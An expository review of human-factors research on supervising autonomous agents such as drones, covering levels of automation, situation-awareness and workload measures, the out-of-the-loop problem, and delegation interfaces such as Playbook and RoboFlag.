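# Supervising Autonomous Agents: Engagement, Situation Awareness and Vigilance

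## What supervisory control is and how awareness is measured

In supervisory control, a person intermittently instructs, and receives information from, a computer that itself controls a process or machine. Airline pilots work this way with their autopilots, as do power station operators and the crews of unmanned aircraft. For about half a century, researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people and equipment work together, have studied how much the supervisor notices, how hard she works, and whether she can take over when the machine fails. Most of their experiments used aircraft, drones and control rooms, but the same questions now arise for people who hand work to AI software agents. The term autonomous agent covers any vehicle, robot or program that pursues an assigned task for some time without human input.

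One person supervising four drones is a common set-up in this research. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours at a time. The vehicles searched an area for targets, tracked the ones they found and destroyed the hostile ones. The students marked places to search on a map, and the software controlled altitude, heading and speed. Each session had six targets, three of them hostile. Required tasks took up 2.1 percent of the session, or about five minutes. The students were busy for 14.6 percent of it, partly with extra tasks such as changing a search area when there was no need to. They spent the remaining time, more than three hours, watching, waiting and doing other things, and the experimenters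 let them bring books, laptops and phones.

### What the supervisor does

The usual definition of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to its resemblance to managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. In the strict sense, one or more operators set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors. Closing a loop means acting, sensing the result and correcting the next action. An autopilot does this when it measures a crosswind and turns the nose into it without the pilot's help. A broader sense also includes computers that expand a command into detailed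 steps, or condense raw data into a display, without immediate feedback. The operator may be unable to tell which of these the computer is doing, because she sees and acts only through it.

Even a simple task can count as supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing doors.

Sheridan divides the person's part into five successive functions. With four drones, the operator first plans which areas to cover and in what order. She then teaches the computer, giving it instructions by marking the map. While the drones fly, she monitors them and makes small adjustments. She intervenes when a drone needs a new task or the automatic control has gone wrong. Afterwards she learns from what happened to improve the next plan. This cycle contains smaller ones. The operator monitors and adjusts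 at very short intervals, intervenes and gives new instructions less often, and applies what she has learned to planning only after a long delay. The functions also trade off against one another. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, point out that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how well the operator planned and instructed.

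*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), another paper from the same year, lists a sixth item between monitoring and intervening, which is discovering that the machine has failed or finished. The five-part version includes this step in monitoring, where it is easy to overlook. It should be listed separately because much of the disagreement about supervision concerns it.

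Sheridan also distinguished two kinds of computer. One kind interacts with the person in terms a person can follow, and in the drone case this is the workstation with the map. The other kind interacts with the task, and each drone carries one. A single workstation can serve many drones, which raises the question of fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise effectively at once. It also means the supervisor works with the drones indirectly. Sheridan and Hennessy accept that she cannot be aware of every event in the system and might be unable to take it all in even if every fact were on her screen.

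### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known way to describe how much the machine does is a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table uses Chen and colleagues' wording to apply the scale to the decision of choosing another route when a drone's sensors detect a new threat on its path.

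| Level | What happens to the route |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator notices the threat and draws a new route unaided |
| 2 | The computer offers every available route |
| 3 | The computer narrows the choice to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one |
| 5 | The computer suggests one and flies it if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer announces a route and flies it unless the operator vetoes it in time |
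| 7 | The computer flies the new route, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | The computer flies it and informs the operator only if she asks |
| 9 | The computer flies it and informs the operator only if its own program selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | The computer flies it and takes no account of the operator |

Under management by consent, the agent proposes an action and waits for the person's approval. Under management by exception, the agent acts unless the person intervenes. Chen and colleagues put consent at about levels 3 to 5 on this scale and exception at about level 6. Only level 5 fits consent exactly, because at levels 3 and 4 the operator must still carry out the choice herself. This difference matters when comparing experiments. In a four-drone study by Cummings and Mitchell, for example, the condition closest to consent was at level 4.

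The two differ in practice when the operator is looking elsewhere. Under consent, the drone stays on its old route towards the threat until she answers, so her inattention delays any change of route. Under exception, the drone takes the new route unless she objects, and if that route is bad, she has missed the chance to stop it. From level 7 upwards, she has no veto and can only correct what the drone has already begun.

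A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which functions are automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) considered both which functions to automate and how far, and divided the work into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action. For the drone, these are sensing the object, working out that it is a threat and that the route crosses it, choosing another route, and flying it. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. For example, two workstations might both require approval before a drone turns, but one shows the operator the camera picture and the terrain, while the other shows a red icon and a button. Both are at level 5 for the decision, yet the operator at the second has far less information for judging it because the machine has also taken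 over the analysis. The degree of automation therefore means how much of the work across all four stages the machine does.

### Acting and knowing

The two workstations also show why the phrase "human in the loop" is confusing. It can mean that a person takes part in control, so that her actions change what the machine does, or that she is kept informed, as a colleague might be about a project. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) find both meanings in the older literature on automation and complain that current writing about AI conflates them. They would drop the loop metaphor for most deployed decision systems because the results do not feed back into the system. A program that sorts benefit claims, for example, sends its decision onward and has no sensor to observe the result. A drone does receive such feedback, so the metaphor fits, provided the writer specifies which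 loop is meant.

A person can be in the information loop but not the control loop, or the reverse. Somebody who watches a drone closely but cannot redirect it is only in the information loop. The reverse is more worrying because it looks like control. Olson and Sarter tested airline pilots in a simulator with automation that needed their consent. Chen and colleagues report that under time pressure the pilots often had difficulty detecting conflicts before they approved, especially when the automation did more than they expected. The pilots were approving things they had not understood, even though nothing went ahead without their consent.

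In the out-of-the-loop problem, an operator removed from active control is slower or worse at noticing a failure and taking over. The problem joins the two meanings of "loop". The operator is no longer in the control loop, and the claim is that this also takes her out of the information loop. Wilson and colleagues read Endsley and Kiris, whose 1995 paper is a standard source on the problem, as writing mainly about information. Testing whether people can stay informed about a process they no longer act on requires a measure of how well informed they are.

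### Three levels of situation awareness

Most human-factors researchers use Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An operator has the first level if she sees that drone 3 has turned east. She has the second if she knows that it turned to avoid a threat and has left part of its search area uncovered, and the third if she can foresee that drones 3 and 4 will soon be searching the same ground.

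Each level can fail separately, and perception fails surprisingly easily. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, described by Chen and colleagues, participants watched video from one aerial and one ground vehicle and had to report whenever the icon of a target they had already found jumped to a new place on the map. They missed most of these jumps, especially when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. Projection can fail even when scores for perception and understanding are high. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, operators supervising four drones each scored highest on perception and understanding under management by exception, but not on projection, and they wrongly destroyed more targets than operators with less automation did. Measuring only whether operators knew the current state of their drones would have made that condition look successful.

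### Measuring awareness and workload

Endsley's measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions that have definite answers, such as where drone 2 is, which drone has too little fuel to finish its search, and which one will reach the edge of its area first. These three questions test the three levels of situation awareness in order. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record and resumes the run, usually repeating the process several times in a session. The score is the share of correct answers, often with a separate figure for each kind of question.

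The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, relies on the operator's own judgement. R. M. Taylor developed it from interviews with aircrew. After a run the operator rates, commonly from 1 to 7, how much the situation demanded of her attention (D), how much attention she had to supply (S), and how well she understood what was going on (U). A longer form spreads the same three headings over ten items. The score is

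SA = U − (D − S)

so that understanding counts in full, less whatever the demand exceeded the supply by.

SART's formula is one reason the two measures can disagree. An operator might rate her understanding at 6 and her supply of attention at 5. In a quiet hour, with demand at 2, her score is 6 − (2 − 5) = 9. In a busy hour, with demand at 6, it is 6 − (6 − 5) = 5. Her score falls by almost half, even though she rates her understanding the same both times, because SART includes demand, which other instruments treat as part of workload.

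A deeper reason, which no change to the formula would remove, is that people cannot report what they do not know they missed. If drone 3 takes a new route while the operator is reading a message, a SAGAT question about its position will reveal that she missed the change, but her SART rating at the end will be as high as if nothing had happened. SAGAT can also underestimate awareness. It blanks the screens and so tests memory, which means an operator who deliberately relies on the display for fuel levels, and knows where to find them, will seem ignorant of them. She may also start to study whatever the last set of questions covered. SAGAT also requires pausing the task, which is possible in a simulator but not in a live mission. It is still the better evidence of whether an operator would catch a failure. SART is closer to a record of her confidence, which is worth having because a supervisor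 who feels well informed has little reason to look again.

The standard questionnaire for workload, the mental demand a task places on the operator, is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland. The operator gives a rating from 0 to 100 on each of six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and her own performance, where a worse performance gets a higher number. In the full version, she also compares the scales in all fifteen pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by fifteen. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings.

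Low workload is not necessarily a sign of good supervision. In a 2002 study by Ruff and colleagues, operators with up to four drones and an aid that was right 95 percent of the time reported more workload under management by consent than under management by exception, because they double-checked the machine. Across the study, awareness was also highest under consent. Some of the workload came from staying informed. Workload also differs from engagement, which is the attention and effort the operator gives. The MIT students interacted with their drones about seven times as much as the mission required. But that figure counts only their use of the interface, so the experimenters had to film the room to distinguish a student who stared at the map for an hour from one who spent the hour on her phone.

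### Four views of the supervisor's place

Researchers and designers hold four different views on how a person should relate to autonomous agents. The first is that operators should keep doing part of the work, so its supporters favour intermediate levels of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents these levels as a way to keep people involved and aware. The second is that operators should delegate, giving an agent a goal, plan or constraint and leaving it to work out the details and act on them. The third, management by exception, is that agents should run on their own and call on the operator only when something needs her, because her attention is scarce and the number of agents that need it grows each year. The fourth and most sceptical view is that safety should not depend on people watching at all, and that designers should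 build systems that stay safe even when nobody notices a fault.

The first disagreement is about how well people can keep watch. If the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare signals as time spent watching grows, is severe and hard to prevent, then a supervisor managing by exception may miss the exception, and the sceptics' case is stronger. The case for having operators keep a share of the work also depends on whether more automation makes people worse at recovering from its failures. The case for delegation depends on whether giving directions keeps a supervisor better informed than monitoring does, or whether she stops following events once the instructions are out. If something can keep her engaged through hours like those of the MIT students, much of the argument for taking safety out of her hands no longer holds. Finally, nearly all the evidence comes from machines whose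 state an experimenter can freeze and check, such as a drone with a position on a map. When a software agent is halfway through a long piece of office work, it is harder to say what the supervisor ought to know at any given moment, and so harder to tell whether she knows it.

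## The view that operators should keep doing part of the work

Supporters of shared control want the operator to keep making some decisions or doing some of the work, even where a machine could manage without her. They accept that this can look inefficient on an ordinary day. But the operator has to take over when the machine fails, and they think she can do that only if she has been working on the task all along. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants.

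### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the plant. He automates every task he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or fit together, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

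Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when she takes over. If the output then swings, she will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her adjustment. The process is probably in an unusual state by then too, so she needs more skill than she did when she ran it by hand every day.

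An operator's knowledge of the plant fades as well. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience, and reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had built up under manual control, which later operators would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information.

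Bainbridge also did not think that watching would keep operators prepared, since people cannot attend well to a quiet display for much more than half an hour. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators at some plants have to write readings in a log, but she pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge considered the next irony more serious. The company installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and now it asks the operator to check the controller's work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than the operator and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company bought the computer because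 human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear why the operator's judgement should settle the matter.

This step of the argument is weaker than the steps about skill, because a result can be easy to check even when it was hard to produce. A drone operator who could never calculate a route can still see that the drone is in the wrong valley. The loss of practice is harder to overcome, and it grows as the machine improves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

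Her remedies included simulator practice and a short period of hands-on control in every shift. She also wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. Where a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she thought the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. But she thought some ways of sharing the work would not help. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

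### Why operators fall out of the loop

Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and other people's studies. Endsley tested similar ideas in the laboratory, first with Esin Kiris and then with David Kaber. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) lists four possible causes of the out-of-the-loop problem: lost skill, less checking, changed feedback and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Skill fades too slowly for a short experiment to reveal much about its loss, but the other three can affect an operator within a single session.

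There is fairly direct evidence that operators check less under automation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review of the field, cites several studies in which operators looked at the raw instruments less often when automation was working than when they had control themselves. It also describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in a simplified flight simulator. Participants who monitored the engine gauges themselves detected over 70 percent of the malfunctions. When automation monitored the gauges and participants had to steer and manage fuel by hand, they caught far fewer of the automation's failures. This drop did not occur when supervising the automation was their only task. The participants seem to have shifted their attention to the work that visibly needed it, which is sensible as long as the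 automation works.

Feedback can get worse even if the operator looks as often as before. An automatic controller that corrects for a developing fault also hides it, because the readings the operator would have noticed stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing an engine over the Pacific. The autopilot kept compensating, so the pilot did not know about the loss, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side. Sometimes the display itself is poor. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, the crew had apparently entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Gouraud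 and colleagues note that the unit appeared on the selection button and not on the display.

The fourth cause, passive processing, matters most to the case for shared control. An operator who has to choose a route must compare the options and work out what each would lead to, while one who only has to approve a route can look at the same map without doing either. Bainbridge cited memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning, and she wondered whether a display that was too easy to read would teach operators less about the plant. On this account, an operator can watch attentively and still not understand the situation well enough to take over.

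Endsley's 2000 talk *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* used the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, as an example. The crew entered R into the navigation computer because their map used that letter for Rozo, a nearby beacon. In the computer's database, R meant a different beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew noticed more than a minute later that they were off course, then spent several minutes trying to work out why while the aircraft kept descending. A late change of runway had also left them short of time, so the accident alone cannot show that passive processing was to blame.

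### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Endsley and Kiris tested whether poor awareness and slow recovery would occur together. They gave participants a car-navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Five conditions gave the participants different amounts of control: they worked without help, with the system's recommendations, under management by consent, under management by exception, or with the system deciding and acting alone. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

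People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand. The delay was smaller at the intermediate levels. Awareness also fell most under full automation, but only at the second of Endsley's three levels, understanding. Participants with automation perceived the basic facts about as well as those without it.

The participants did no worse on the basic facts, which suggests that they had not simply stopped looking. They had taken in the facts without working out what those facts meant for the decision, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness. This is the best single result for the hands-on view, because it links a cause to a loss of awareness and to a delay when the person takes over. The link between awareness and delay is only a correlation, though. A participant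 who has made no decisions for a while might be slow because she is out of practice, however well she understands the situation.

### Ten ways to divide a task

A later experiment compared many more ways of sharing the work. Kaber and Endsley described it in their 1997 paper, and Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) appears to give the fuller account. They split the task into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The person and the computer shared the monitoring at every level of automation except the first, where the person did it alone, and the last, where the computer did. The levels also differed in who did the other three functions.

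| Level | Generates options | Selects | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
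| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

(Level 9 uses "supervisory control" in a narrower sense than Sheridan's, for a computer that does everything while a person helps to monitor and can step in.)

Thirty students did a task much like a simple video game. Boxes of different sizes and colours moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. The students earned points for each box they eliminated and lost points for each one that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students had to choose which to eliminate first. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters asked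 SAGAT questions three times.

While the automation was working, the students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out or did so alone. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to plan, as in shared control, decision support, blended decision making and automated decision making. This fits Ephrath's finding that checking a computer's advice can take more effort than the advice saves. Sharing the selection made no measurable difference. The count of missed boxes favoured more automation, however, with the most missed under manual control and the fewest under the rigid system and automated decision making.

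The clearest support for hands-on work came from the computer's failures. Students recovered better if they had been helping to carry out the actions, picking boxes one at a time. They recovered worst after batch processing and automated decision making, which let them line up boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on boxes further down the queue rather than on what was happening at that moment. Batch processing is an intermediate level of automation, and it had been among the best levels while the computer worked, so recommending "intermediate automation" in general is too vague to be useful.

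The awareness results fit poorly with the hands-on view. As in the navigation study, only understanding differed between levels of automation, but here it was better when the computer selected the boxes or shared the selection. It was therefore better under full automation than under manual control. The researchers attribute this to students having too little time to take in the whole screen when they had to plan and choose as well as monitor. Automated decision making gave students better understanding but one of the slowest recoveries, so the link that Endsley and Kiris had found between awareness and recovery did not hold.

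No level came out well on every measure. Action support came closest, since students using it did a lot of work in normal operation and recovered well, but it was among the levels with poorer understanding. The ten-minute trials were too short for students to get bored or lose skills, which limits what the experiment can show about long supervision. Each failure also took away all the computer's help at once, and Bainbridge had pointed out that complete breakdowns are fairly easy to spot. A computer that kept running but chose the wrong boxes would have been a harder test of whether students were paying attention.

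### Adding a second task

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, also gave participants a second task, monitoring a gauge while they did a dynamic control task. They automated the main task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time and included fully manual and fully automated control for comparison. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, seems to describe the same experiment. It reports thirty participants and lists the levels of automation as batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation.

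Batch processing again produced the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels of automation produced better awareness, but participants with better awareness did not perform better or have less work to do. How long the automation ran affected gauge monitoring more than its level did. When it handled the main task for more of the time, participants had attention to spare and monitored the gauge better.

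Johnson (2025), a conference paper on how people and automation should share work, cites this experiment as evidence that intermediate levels and adaptive automation improved performance over fully manual and fully automatic control. But according to the abstract of the 2004 paper, low-level automation produced the best performance, and the better awareness at intermediate levels did not improve performance. The experiment supports the claim that sharing work keeps people better informed, but it does not show that being better informed helped them do the task better.

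Another experiment suggests that keeping even a small share of the work may help operators. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014), pilots always steered and did a monitoring task by hand, but the computer's share of the targeting varied. Under full automation, the computer found and identified each target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, it did everything except the release, which the pilot controlled. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they controlled the release. They steered least accurately when they did all the targeting themselves, so leaving them too much work also hurt their performance. However, the monitoring task was separate from the automated one, so the faster responses are not evidence that a pilot could take over the targeting if the computer failed.

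### What shared work costs

The experiments also support the main objection, which is that sharing the work lowers performance and cannot scale to many agents. Students let more boxes through under manual control than under any other arrangement, and joint planning slowed them down. The problem grows with the number of agents. If an operator's share of the work takes fifteen seconds of every minute for each drone, four drones fill her time and a fifth has to wait. Bainbridge herself described similar evidence, a study by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results when there was a single thing to control, but an autopilot gave better results in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

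Kaber and Endsley reply that the usual comparison counts only normal running. They think designers automate as much as they can to cut workload and staff, without accounting for what happens when the automation fails. A later meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues supported them on one point: more automation tended to go with worse performance after a failure. Kaber and Endsley also expected safer operation to save money on, for example, machine wear, wasted material, overtime and compensation claims. They gave no figures, so their argument is a reason to measure the costs of failure but doesn't show that shared control is cheaper.

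They also reply that the operator need not always do the same share of every task. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley has designers choose a level of automation separately for each function and allows the level for a task to change as needs change. With four drones, an operator might work closely with one over a difficult area and leave the other three to search on their own. Action support also lets a computer take over some of the effort of carrying out a plan without leaving the person idle.

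This is a reasonable answer for a handful of agents, but it partly gives up the original argument. The operator is out of the loop for the three drones she has left alone, and if one of them fails she has to work out what it was doing before she can help. She should have less to catch up on with a drone than with a chemical plant, but with thirty drones she would have to catch up at almost every failure. Bainbridge accepted a limit of this kind even for a single plant. She thought a manual shutdown could be good enough if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

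## The view that operators should direct agents by delegating tasks

Supporters of delegation think a person should direct agents the way a manager directs capable staff. A manager explains some jobs step by step and hands over others in a sentence, depending on the job, the time available and how much she trusts the person doing it. Similarly, the operator decides what she wants and how much of the method to leave to the agent, and she can choose differently each time. Unlike the hands-on view, this doesn't require her to keep a fixed share of the work.

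The best-known case for delegation is *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), by Christopher Miller, of the research company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman. They compared delegation with two alternatives. With static automation, a designer divides the work once, before anyone knows what a particular mission will need. With adaptive automation, the machine changes its own share as the situation or the operator's state changes. Under delegation, which they call adaptable automation, the operator changes the machine's share. They expect this to improve awareness and performance and to even out workload. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007), a design paper by Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, gives the main reason for leaving the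 choice to the operator. If automation adapts without the operator's approval or knowledge, its unpredictability may outweigh its benefits.

### What an operator can delegate

According to Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, a supervisor who delegates a task stays responsible for the result and keeps the authority that goes with it. She has to know what the subordinate can and cannot do, and the subordinate has to know the field well enough to fill in whatever she leaves out. They also need a shared language for tasks, goals and limits. Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which the table illustrates with a search by drones.

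| Instruction | Example | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find the missing truck | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| Plan | Sweep the valley from north to south, then follow the river | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Constraint | Keep away from the village | Avoid this, or report that it cannot |
| Stipulation | Photograph the bridge on the way | Include this, or report that it cannot |
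| Policy | An early finish matters more than a quiet route | Choose whatever scores best under the policy |

A policy is useful when the operator cannot foresee the choices the agent will face. The simplest policy is a set of rules that add or subtract points. Suppose the operator gives 10 points for finishing before dark and subtracts 4 for crossing a busy road. A plan that crosses the road and finishes in time scores 6, and a plan that avoids the road and finishes late scores 0. The agent therefore crosses the road, although the operator never mentioned either plan.

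How much detail an operator gives is separate from how much authority she hands over. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, illustrates this with a business trip. A manager can ask an assistant to get her to Los Angeles on Monday, or she can name the booking site and ask for a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. In either case she can insist on approving each booking or wait for the tickets. She can also limit the resources, for example by requiring her approval for anything over $100.

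Delegation is compatible with both management by consent and management by exception, even when the operator hands over a whole search in one command. Miller would allow different levels of authority within a single mission. For example, a drone might need approval before takeoff, have full authority over its route to the target, and only recommend which photographs to take.

### The Playbook and one search mission

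Miller and his colleagues built this idea into an interface called Playbook. The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and trained players know roughly what to do but adjust the details on the field. Playbook's equivalent is a shared library of tasks. Each play at the top of the library divides into smaller tasks, which divide again until they reach actions that a drone's control software can carry out by itself. Miller and Parasuraman argue that delegation needs a shared hierarchy of this kind so that the operator can give an instruction at any level and the machine can locate it in the hierarchy.

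A planning program sits between the operator and the drones. It checks whether her instructions are feasible, alerts her if they aren't and fills in whatever she has left open. A separate program makes small adjustments during the flight. In one prototype, for planning attacks on airfields, the planner could produce a workable plan for several aircraft from as few as five selections: the play, a target, a home base and two meeting points. The prototype handled plans and stipulations, but Miller expected that handling goals and constraints would require further changes to the software.

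Suppose an operator with four drones has to find a truck in a wooded valley. Her library includes a play called "search area", which consists of taking off, flying to the area, sweeping it, photographing anything that looks like the target and returning.

At the highest level, the operator takes a few seconds to select the play, draw a line round the valley, mark the home base and press a button. The planner then assigns each drone a part of the valley and sets how high the drones fly and in what order they search. She knows what the drones are for and roughly where they will be, but she could not say where drone 3 should be in ten minutes.

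At the middle level, she opens the play and settles some of the smaller tasks herself. She sends drone 3 to the river because it has the best camera for searching under trees. She tells the others to start at the northern end, where someone last saw the truck, and forbids all the drones to fly over the village. The planner still works out the routes. If drone 3 cannot reach the river and return on its fuel without crossing the village, the planner must report this, and she can relax the constraint or send another drone.

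At the lowest level, she draws drone 3's route along the riverbank point by point, sets its height and tells it to photograph the bridge from the east. Meanwhile, she can leave the other three under the general play. She now knows exactly what drone 3 should be doing at each moment, but she may have spent several minutes on one of the four drones.

### Competence, workload and unpredictability

These choices illustrate a trade-off that Miller and Parasuraman describe between a system's competence, its operator's workload and its unpredictability. Competence here means how well the person and the machine together can do the right thing across many situations, and unpredictability means how hard it is for the operator to know what the automation will do. A more competent system behaves differently in different circumstances, which requires more decisions. With a given design, those decisions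 add to the operator's workload if she makes them, to unpredictability if the machine does, and to both if they share them.

A better planner or display can ease the tradeoff between the operator's effort and the drones' unpredictability, but Miller and Parasuraman's main proposal is to let the operator choose the balance. She can accept some unpredictability from three drones over empty woodland and spend her effort on the one near the village. Constraints are especially useful because they prevent many unwelcome surprises with little effort. Forbidding flight over the village, for example, takes only a moment and leaves all the planner's other options open.

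An operator who can choose the level of detail has another decision to make, and must then remember what she chose. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise US Air Force experiments in which participants assigned new imaging tasks to several drones and then rerouted the drones accordingly. The experimenters set the level of automation for each of these two steps to low or high. Participants finished both steps faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. A follow-up with a heavier workload produced evidence of mode errors, in which people acted on a false belief about how the automation was set up.

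This is a problem for Playbook, which encourages this sort of mixture. The evidence against Playbook is indirect, because participants did not choose the levels. A supporter could reply that an operator who decides to route drone 3 by hand is more likely to remember it than one who finds that an experimenter has switched the automation off. That seems plausible for a decision made a few minutes ago, but less so for one made an hour ago by an operator supervising a dozen drones.

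### The RoboFlag experiments

The first substantial tests of a delegation interface used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants used a simple version of Playbook and, depending on the condition, could call automated plays, direct robots by hand from point to point, or do both.

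In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although they reported slightly more workload. Both results fit the theory. A fixed division of labour works badly against an unpredictable opponent, and the extra workload seems to come from having more choices to make.

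The third experiment is harder for supporters of delegation to explain. It compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether participants could give a play to one robot or to several. Participants performed better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. Delegation is supposed to help most when there are too many agents to handle one at a time. Perhaps participants with eight robots had no time to use the choices the interface gave them, in which case a small set of good plays might have served them just as well.

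Parasuraman and Peter Squire later studied how switching between tasks slows operators, in *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010). Participants again played capture the flag, this time with four or eight semi-autonomous robots. They acted faster when they repeated the same kind of action than when they switched to another, and switching took longer at a high level of automation than at a low one. The number of robots did not affect how much each switch slowed them. Operators could still lose more time in total with eight robots, since they may have to switch more often.

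The slower switching under high automation suggests that delegation saves effort while things go to plan, but that the operator must make up some of it when she returns. An operator who has left a robot to run a play must find out what it has been doing before she can give it a sensible new order. Freedy and colleagues accepted that both workload and switching times might be drawbacks. They said that the 2005 experiments had "partially validated" the idea in a relatively simple game, and called for tests in realistic military scenarios.

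### RoboLeader and the single lead agent

Another way to give an operator fewer things to deal with is to have one agent manage the others. The US Army Research Laboratory developed such an agent, called RoboLeader. It collects information from a team of robots, works out what they should do and sends them instructions, while the operator deals only with RoboLeader.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested this view with thirty people in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*. Each participant commanded a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city: their own manned vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle ahead of it and an unmanned aircraft. Participants had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart, reroute them when reports of threats or blocked roads came in, and watch camera views all around the manned vehicle to mark armed civilians and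 armed civilian vehicles. The experimenters paused each mission five times to ask questions about the situation, much as in SAGAT.

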